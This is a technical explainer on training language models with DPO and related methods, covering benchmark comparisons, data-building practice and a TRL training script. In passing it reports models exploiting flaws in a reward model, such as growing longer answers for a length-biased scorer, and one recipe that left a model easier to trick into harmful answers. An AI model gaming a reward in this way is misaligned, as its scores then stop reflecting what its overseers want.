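All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generated answers while another learned from them, and every *s* training steps the software updated the generating copy to match the learning one. Training is online when *s* = 1 and semi-online when *s* is 5, 10 or 100. In offline training, the generating copy never changes. The offline run was a strong baseline because its answers came from the starting model and were scored in the same way as those in the other runs.

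For mathematics, an automatic checker marked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random. The software skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. For general chat, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

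The Math500 score is the percentage of 500 competition problems solved. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge, here a version of GPT-4, compares each of the model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage the model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
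| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | not reported | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO improved results on each benchmark about half as much as online DPO. In mathematics, all the methods that generated new answers during training finished within 2 points of each other, with standard errors of just over 1 point. So it made little difference whether the model trained with the DPO loss or GRPO, or whether the answers were fresh at every step or up to 100 steps old.

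The chat results are less clear-cut. Online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4 with GPT-4o as the judge. On AlpacaEval, online DPO improved on the starting model by 56 points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by 31 points, from 32.0 to 62.8, when GPT-4o was. Answers also tended to grow longer during chat training because the reward model scored longer answers higher.

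Semi-online training uses hardware more efficiently. If the generating copy stays the same for 100 steps, the software can produce all the answers for those steps in parallel, without waiting for each update. But the answers can't be too old. In the chat task, where 32 steps covered the whole set of prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues found *s* = 100 too unstable.

Refreshing the answers brings other risks. In every online and semi-online run on mathematics, the model's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer choices, which reduces the variety of its answers. Some runs also collapsed into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. Training on one kind of task could hurt performance on another. Online DPO on chat alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Mixing chat and mathematics from the start avoided this, giving 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval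 with GPT-4o as judge. These experiments all used one starting model, so the gaps may be larger or smaller with other models.

### Coverage

One explanation for the advantage of fresh answers is coverage, the extent to which the training data includes the kinds of answers the best policy would give. Suppose the starting model writes a very good kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts. Among 1,000 pairs sampled from that model, only about two will contain such an answer. If an early update raises its frequency to one in ten, about 190 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one, so the model will have far more of these answers to learn from.

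Poor coverage can also lead DPO to favour answers that nobody has compared. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the first two answers. RLHF would avoid this policy, since its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy generates. Even if the third answer's reference probability were 0.01, the DPO loss on this pair would not depend on that answer.

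Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how much fresh answers can save. Their number *C* measures how poorly the sampled answers cover those of the best policy, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, offline training needs at least about

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

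pairs in the worst case, while repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers need about

$$n_{\mathrm{fresh}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where *R* limits how far the policy can be from the starting model. Both formulas leave out constants and some smaller factors. With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 5 and ε = 0.1, they give 100,000 and about 3,900. Poor coverage makes the early rounds expensive under either method, but with fresh answers each round improves the coverage of the next.

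The proof covers a simple kind of policy and assumes that each round adds new labels that follow people's true preferences. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues labelled answers with a reward model instead. Before training, their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 32.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of offline DPO raised the score to 41.3, while three rounds with fresh answers gave 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4. The final gap of 4 points is far smaller than the 30-point gap Lanchantin and colleagues found on the same benchmark, but the models, reward models and schedules all differed.

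### The role of a separate reward model

Coverage does not explain why online training helps when its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. In that case, the reward model's labels on new responses add no information about what people prefer, and under ideal conditions RLHF and DPO should reach the same policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested this on summarisation with Pythia, a family of small open models. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, even though both used the same loss, settings and number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved a model already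 trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. If extra samples made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts barely changed the result. They accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap, but in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

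The separate reward model predicted preferences better than the implicit reward of a DPO policy, even on held-out pairs of the same kind as the training data. Swamy and colleagues argue that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer examples. Online training then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size. If they are right, online training should help less on tasks where writing a good answer is as easy as recognising one.

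Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also found that a separate reward model fits preferences better than the policy does. They suggest that this is because the policy has too much freedom. When they flipped preference labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the reward model could not, even though both used the same underlying network.

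Their method, DP3O, tries to get the benefit of a reward model without any sampling. It fits a reward model to the pairs, uses it to estimate the probability *p̂* that the chosen answer in each pair really is better, and trains the policy to match. With *m* for the margin, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

The setting α controls how much weight the original label keeps, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. If α is 0 and the reward model estimates a 73% preference, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing the margin up. DP3O therefore treats a slight preference differently from a clear one, even if each pair has only one label.

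Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a larger reward model to stand in for true human preferences. Each score below is the average of the trained model's win rates against the starting model and against the chosen answers in the dataset. The middle columns give the scores after training with some of the labels reversed.

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time (hours) |
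|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, but with the original labels it closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO, in 42% less time. With noisy labels, DP3O performed better, because iterative DPO relies on its reward model's scores in every round and repeats that model's errors. When 45% of the labels were reversed, iterative DPO got worse with each round and ended far below offline DPO. Iterative training therefore makes sense only if the scorer is reliable. Even with good labels, iterative DPO did not overtake offline DPO until its third round.

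### Where the explanations conflict

In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the online DPO run scored 5 points higher than the offline run. The same checker labelled the answers in both runs and neither used a learned reward model, so the lack of one cannot explain the gap. Coverage fits this result well, because the checker gave every fresh answer a new label that was almost always correct. But the theory of Kim and colleagues does not apply to the experiments of Swamy or Zhang, where fresh answers were labelled by a reward model trained only on the original pairs.

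The two papers that emphasise reward models also disagree on whether a reward model's judgements alone improve results. In one experiment by Swamy and colleagues, all the original pairs came from the starting model. Sampling new answers from that model and labelling them with a reward model gave about the same result as offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues gained nearly 5 points by using a reward model's judgements on pairs they already had. The difference may be that their method, DP3O, uses the reward model's probabilities, while Swamy and colleagues used only its ranking of the answers, but neither paper tests this directly.

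Most likely, both causes are real and their importance depends on the scorer. An accurate checker, or a reward model trained on much more data than the developer has, adds information every time it scores a new answer, which makes sampling worthwhile. A reward model fitted to the developer's own pairs adds no information, but it can still extract more from those pairs than DPO does.

### Where developers use DPO now

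*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as split into two tracks, with online reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, and preference optimisation for open-ended tasks. Many open-weight models go through both. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of a modern recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models trained with all three in that order.

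*Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes a variation on this sequence. Its developers first trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one, then ran a short DPO stage that took little compute, and then alternated reinforcement learning with short rounds of SFT.

Mistral AI trained its Ministral 3 Instruct models (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with SFT, followed directly by online DPO as the final stage. For each prompt, the current policy generated two answers and a reward model chose between them. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. It was also particularly useful against faults in the model's own output, such as answers that never end, because online training penalises these faults as they appear, even if a fixed dataset may contain no examples of them.

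Other developers skip DPO. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 went straight from SFT to a version of GRPO because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses GRPO even to improve the quality of open-ended responses, which are scored by a publicly available reward model. Its developers used only the prompts from a dataset of preference pairs. They put this stage last to limit the time the model had to exploit flaws in the reward model.

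Smaller projects may still find DPO easier to get working. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model specialised in statistics, switched to DPO after running into several problems with GRPO. Its most balanced model across three benchmarks came from SFT followed by DPO, and that model was the starting point for a last round of fine-tuning.

### Choosing a method

Offline DPO is usually the best place to start for a change of tone or style, where no program can check the answer but a few people can easily say which version they prefer. It takes little enough compute to repeat with better data, which is likely to help more than changing the algorithm. Online training is worth the extra compute when a reliable scorer exists and the model still has a lot of room to improve.

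| Task | Available data or scorer | Budget | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New format or behaviour that the model rarely produces | Good example answers | Low | SFT |
| Style, tone or helpfulness | Preference pairs close to the model's own answers | Low | Offline DPO |
| Style, tone or helpfulness | Preference pairs very different from the model's own answers | Low | SFT on the chosen answers, then offline DPO |
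| Open-ended answers | Many preference pairs, some with doubtful labels | Medium | DP3O |
| Open-ended answers | Prompts and a reliable reward model or LLM judge | Medium | Semi-online DPO |
| Open-ended answers | Prompts and a reliable reward model or LLM judge | High | Online DPO or GRPO |
| Mathematics or code that the model sometimes gets right | Problems and an automatic checker | Medium to high | Semi-online DPO or GRPO |
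| Mathematics or code that the model never gets right | Worked solutions | Low to medium | SFT, then online training once some answers succeed |
| General assistant with many abilities | Example answers, preference pairs and checkers | High | SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning |

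## Building the preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. To build a dataset, a developer chooses prompts, generates answers, decides which answer to each prompt is better, filters the pairs and removes any that overlap with the tests used to evaluate the model.

### Choosing prompts

Prompts should resemble the requests the finished model will receive. A developer who has already run SFT can reuse many of the SFT prompts, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3*, the institute began with 100,000 prompts, sampled almost evenly across subjects such as chat, mathematics, code and science. It then removed or enlarged one subject at a time and measured the effect.

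Adding prompts on a subject did not always make the model better at it, and extra code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. A pair on a code prompt helps with programming only if one answer contains better code than the other, but the two may differ mainly in something else. The developers therefore designed nine mixtures by hand and chose the one that performed best.

In conversations with several turns, the two versions differed only in the last reply, so the label clearly referred to that reply.

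### Generating the answers

One source of answers is the model to be trained. The rejected answers then contain mistakes the model actually makes, and the chosen answers are ones it can already produce. However, its best answer may not be very good. Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the chance of getting a good one. If one answer in five is good, four samples have a 59% chance of including a good one, and eight samples have an 83% chance.

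Selecting the rejected answer seems to need less care than selecting the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which pairing the best sample with a random other sample worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

Chosen answers from other models can be better, but they may be very different from anything the model being trained would write. Mixing in some of that model's own answers can help. Pan and colleagues added rejected answers from the model they were training to a set of answers from other models. When these additions made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share gave almost the same result. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

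People can also edit a model's answer and use the edited version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The two differ only in the edits, so the label refers to exactly those changes. But editing takes longer than choosing between two answers, and DPO can make both answers less likely when they are nearly identical. A developer can also deliberately damage a good answer to create the rejected one.

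### Deciding which answer is better

People are the natural choice for judging matters of taste, such as whether a text follows a house style, but they are slow and expensive, so large datasets usually rely on an LLM judge. For Tülu 3, an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute, GPT-4o scored answers to 271,000 prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt.

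LLM judges are imperfect substitutes for people. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Judges also tend to rate longer answers higher, and a model trained on their labels can learn to write longer answers.

The third option is a rule, such as an automatic checker for mathematics or code. Geng and colleagues tested a much cruder rule, which always labels the answer from the larger of two models in the same family as preferred. For answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the rule's labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. Training with the rule's labels gave an average score of 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels.

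### The delta learning hypothesis

The size rule works even when both models are weaker than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues explain this with the delta learning hypothesis. They propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between the two answers (the "delta"), even if the chosen answer is no better than the model's own and SFT on it would not help.

In one test, the student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which solved 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7%, and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 44.4%. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the student's accuracy, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%.

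A simpler experiment measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the student towards three headings, but DPO pushed it far past three, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. Using DPO to change a model's style carries this risk because the preference pairs indicate a direction but not where to stop.

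A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain the result. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from the distributions π<sub>c</sub> and π<sub>r</sub>, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an answer makes up 30% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.5. With a beta of 1, the answer's weight grows by a factor of 1.5, but with a beta of 0.1 it grows by a factor of 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. The formula doesn't keep the answer's frequency at 30%. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 and the policy stays at the reference model, which fits the last row of the table. Real training usually stops well before it reaches this minimum.

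Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes. Each model's weights define a direction in space. Training the student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors add noise, but with many dimensions the noise rarely lines up with the student's own errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must stop early enough, because long training also copies the teachers' errors.

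The practical recipe, with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected answers from the 1.5B model, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o's judgements, raised it to 63.0.

However, the same recipe reduced the student's average score on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, mostly because the student became easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause was the 3B model, which is itself easier to trick than the 1.5B model. The Tülu 3 data also lowered the safety score, to 87.3, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

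### The quality of the chosen answer

To find out how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they matched the student's own level, and made little difference after that.

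Two datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from a model almost as strong (14B or 32B). During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

Pan and colleagues trained the same student but concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a reward model and tried different pairings. Before DPO, the student scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

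| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Third best | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the AlpacaEval score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by at most 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran a second test to separate the effects. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4.

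The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even the weakest pairs in the table doubled the AlpacaEval score, which is consistent with delta learning. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. The large effects in Pan's results are on AlpacaEval, which measures how much a judge likes the answers. On GSM8K, the quality of the chosen answer made little difference in Pan's results too. A sensible approach is to make sure the better answer is clearly better, then spend any remaining effort on the chosen answers, especially if the aim is to improve how the model writes.

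The chosen answers matter even more when they stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones at each step. Pan and colleagues show that DPO with a small beta then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In their test, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT alone. A developer with this setup could save effort by running SFT instead.

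### Olmo 3's DPO stage

The Olmo 3 developers used delta learning for their thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They had already run SFT on a large amount of such reasoning. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used those answers as the chosen half of preference pairs, with rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9.

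The final datasets contained 150,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter thinking model and 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Each model was trained on its dataset once. Too much preference training made the models worse, so the developers tried several dataset sizes and learning rates to stop training near the best point. They chose between the resulting models using benchmarks and their own impressions from talking to the models.

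DPO also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the same ten benchmarks, with one run per method.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO raised the model's score from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but lowered it from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

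For the Instruct models, which answer without a reasoning stage, the developers added pairs labelled by an LLM judge. Their first attempt used a newer judge and stronger answer-writing models than their previous dataset but brought no improvement. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, leaving little difference to learn from. They fixed this by always including answers from weaker models and rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

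| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Previous dataset | 55.5 |
| New judge and stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker models and the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

The chosen answer tended to be longer in both kinds of pairs. It was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-rule pairs. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The model's answers became much shorter and its scores on mathematics benchmarks fell, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter version in informal tests. That version also performed better after reinforcement learning.

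### The bias from using only two models

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. DPO can then learn the habit instead of the difference in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this signal is.

Take a surface feature, such as bullet points, that appears in a fraction *p<sub>c</sub>* of the chosen answers and *p<sub>r</sub>* of the rejected ones. Suppose we have to guess which answer in a pair is the chosen one from this feature alone, and we guess at random if both answers have it or neither does. If the two models write independently, our accuracy is

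$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers have bullet points, and we guess that the answer with bullets is the chosen one, picking at random when both or neither have them. Only the chosen answer has bullets in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and we guess those correctly. Only the rejected answer has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and we guess those wrongly. The other 38% are ties, and we get half of those right, which adds 19 percentage points and brings the accuracy to 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not change this figure.

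An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose bullet points appear in 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected answers for mathematics, but in 30% of chosen and 80% of rejected answers for code, with equal numbers of prompts. Overall, 55% of both chosen and rejected answers have bullets, so the feature appears useless. But within each subject it predicts the label 75% of the time, and a model can use it because it can tell mathematics from code.

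Using many models weakens the signal, because the model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. The formula then uses the average of *p<sub>c</sub>* − *p<sub>r</sub>* over all the pairings, where positive and negative values cancel. Some bias remains if better models generally use more bullet points.

Curci and colleagues tested the effect with OLMo2-1B-SFT and the preference data that the Allen Institute had built for it. Many models had written the original answers, and an LLM judge had ranked them. DPO on this data raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The researchers then kept the prompts but took the answers from a fixed pair of models, always preferring the larger model's answer. Across five such pairs, the average change was −0.14 points, with results from −0.88 to +0.67.

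This comparison changes both the variety of models and the use of a judge. To separate their effects, Curci and colleagues built another dataset with answers from nine models and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. The table shows the average change in points across seven benchmarks for four other models.

| Model trained | Fixed pairs | Nine models, no judge | Original data with judge |
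|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Variety alone helped three of the four models, but the original data kept most of its advantage. The judge probably explains much of the remaining gap, although the original answers also came from a somewhat different set of models.

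The training records are consistent with the policy having learned a shortcut. With fixed pairs, it learned to separate chosen from rejected answers much more accurately than with the original data, yet its benchmark scores improved less. Length may have been one shortcut, since the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B but only 55% of the original pairs. Formatting may have been another. On GSM8K problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 features, such as bold text and the symbols around the final answer, and for one pair of models it separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly. They did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that they caused the poor results is indirect.

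These findings are hard to reconcile with the large gains that Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 developers got from fixed pairs. Differences between the models being trained may explain part of the gap. The earlier successes mostly involved models of 7 billion parameters or more that had been through SFT but not preference training, whereas Curci and colleagues mainly used smaller models or finished chat assistants. Until someone tests this explanation directly, using several models is the safer choice, and fixed pairs work best as an addition to other data.

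### Filtering and contamination

Some filters apply to only one answer in the pair. The Olmo 3 developers removed pairs if the chosen answer was on an unsuitable topic or identified the model as another company's. They didn't filter the rejected answers, because a bad one can provide a useful contrast.

Faults that appear only in rejected answers can also become shortcuts. Geng and colleagues found that their smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. If many rejected answers end this way, the policy can lower its loss just by learning not to repeat itself. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that the length limit had cut off. Their classifier is also useful for checking the data before training, and it takes little compute. If length and formatting alone predict most of the labels, and training isn't meant to change either one, the data needs more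 work.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have got into the training data. The model may then score well because it has seen the questions before. To find copies, *Olmo 3* compares sequences of eight consecutive tokens, called 8-grams, and removes a training example if it contains at least half of a test question's 8-grams. A question of 27 tokens has 20 of these sequences, so ten matches would be enough. *Olmo 3* makes exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which often match by chance. This method can miss a reworded question.

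A developer's own test prompts should also be kept out of the training data. If a prompt appears in several pairs, those pairs should all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the test will partly measure how well the model has memorised its training data.

### How many pairs to use

Adding more pairs does not always improve the model, even if they are all of similar quality. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, levelled off or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising when the other two began to drop. The best number of pairs therefore depends on which abilities matter most.

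Much smaller sets can still have a clear effect. Pan and colleagues raised their student model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 20.9 with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. A developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the available pairs and compare the results. If the scores are still rising at the full size, more pairs are probably worth collecting. If they peaked earlier, better pairs or a shorter run will help more.

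## Running DPO in the TRL library

TRL is a Python library for training language models after pre-training, and it handles most of the mechanics of a DPO run. It began as a research codebase when PPO was the standard method for preference training, then added DPO and later GRPO as the field adopted newer methods. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation page credits Kashif Rasul with the original DPO code and Quentin Gallouédec with a later rewrite.

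Other projects, such as the fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl, came to depend on TRL, so a renamed argument or a changed default could break software that thousands of people used. For this reason, version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, divided the library into a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part, which includes the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models and GRPO, follows semantic versioning, so only a new major version, such as 2.0, should break existing code. The contents of the experimental part may change or disappear in any release.

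Hugging Face also compared TRL with eight other training libraries. It reports that four have no ready-made preference training and that a fifth, LLaMA-Factory, runs DPO through TRL. TRL works on a single graphics processor (GPU) with little set-up, but some of the others are better suited to very large models.

New versions of TRL come out often. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) described a feature of version 1.14 in September 2026, and that was the fourteenth minor version in a little over five months. The current version, in December, is probably higher. The command `pip show trl` prints the installed version, which is worth recording with the results of every run. All the defaults below come from the documentation of the development code that followed version 1.10.0.

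### Preparing the data

`DPOTrainer`, the class that runs the training, takes a dataset with three columns: `prompt`, `chosen` and `rejected`. Each can hold plain text or a list of messages. With plain text, the trainer joins the prompt and the answer unchanged, so an answer that continues a sentence needs a leading space. In the message format, each message has a role (such as user or assistant) and content.

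Chat models need the message format because they were trained to reply to text in a particular layout, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The layout differs between models, so a chat template stored with the model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) converts a list of messages into the right one. DPOTrainer applies the template automatically to messages but not to plain text, so a chat model trained on plain text would be trained on a different layout from the one used when people chat with it.

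The code below reads pairs from two files with one record per line, each record having the fields `question`, `better` and `worse`.

```python
from datasets import load_dataset

raw = load_dataset("json", data_files={"train": "train.jsonl",

"test": "test.jsonl"})

def to_pair(row):
    return {
        "prompt": [{"role": "user", "content": row["question"]}],
        "chosen": [{"role": "assistant", "content": row["better"]}],
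        "rejected": [{"role": "assistant", "content": row["worse"]}],
    }

pairs = raw.map(to_pair, remove_columns=["question", "better", "worse"])
```

The first line imports the loading function from Datasets, a companion library. The second statement reads the files into a training set and a test set. The function `to_pair` converts one record to the message format, and the last line applies it to every record and drops the old columns.

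In a conversation with several turns, the earlier messages go into `prompt`, and only the final reply goes into `chosen` and `rejected`. If the finished model will run with a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the prompts should start with that message too. Data for models that call external tools also needs a `tools` column that lists the available tools.

TRL also accepts datasets without a `prompt` column. Both answers must then include the prompt, and the trainer treats the opening text they share as the prompt. Hugging Face recommends a separate column. With plain text, if both answers began with "The main reason is", the trainer would treat those words as part of the prompt. This would not change the standard DPO loss, because the shared words have the same log-probability in both answers and cancel, but the logged figures for each answer would exclude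 them.

### The training script

The rest of the script trains a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a first test. It needs TRL and PEFT (the library that provides LoRA), which `pip install trl peft` installs.

```python
from peft import LoraConfig
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

settings = DPOConfig(
    output_dir="dpo-run",
    num_train_epochs=1,
    learning_rate=1e-5,
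    beta=0.1,
    max_length=2048,
    per_device_train_batch_size=2,
    gradient_accumulation_steps=8,
    model_init_kwargs={"dtype": "bfloat16"},
    logging_first_step=True,
    eval_strategy="steps",
    eval_steps=50,
    eval_on_start=True,
)
```

After the two import lines, `DPOConfig` collects the settings:

- `output_dir` is the folder for checkpoints, which are saved states of the run.
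- `num_train_epochs` is the number of passes through the data.
- `learning_rate` sets the size of each update, and `beta` is the beta of the DPO loss.
- `max_length` is the longest sequence, in tokens, that the trainer will process without cutting it.
- `per_device_train_batch_size` is the number of pairs each GPU processes at once.
- `gradient_accumulation_steps` is the number of batches whose gradients the trainer combines before it updates the weights. Here each update uses 2 × 8 = 16 pairs on one GPU, so 5,000 pairs give 313 updates.
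- `model_init_kwargs` passes options to the function that loads the model. This one stores the weights in bfloat16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight.
- `logging_first_step` prints the figures for the very first update.
- The three `eval` settings measure the test pairs before training starts and again every 50 updates. By default TRL runs no evaluation at all.

The final block builds the trainer and runs it.

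```python
trainer = DPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B",
    args=settings,
    train_dataset=pairs["train"],
    eval_dataset=pairs["test"],
    peft_config=LoraConfig(r=16, lora_alpha=32,
                           target_modules="all-linear"),
)
trainer.train()
trainer.save_model("dpo-run/final")
```

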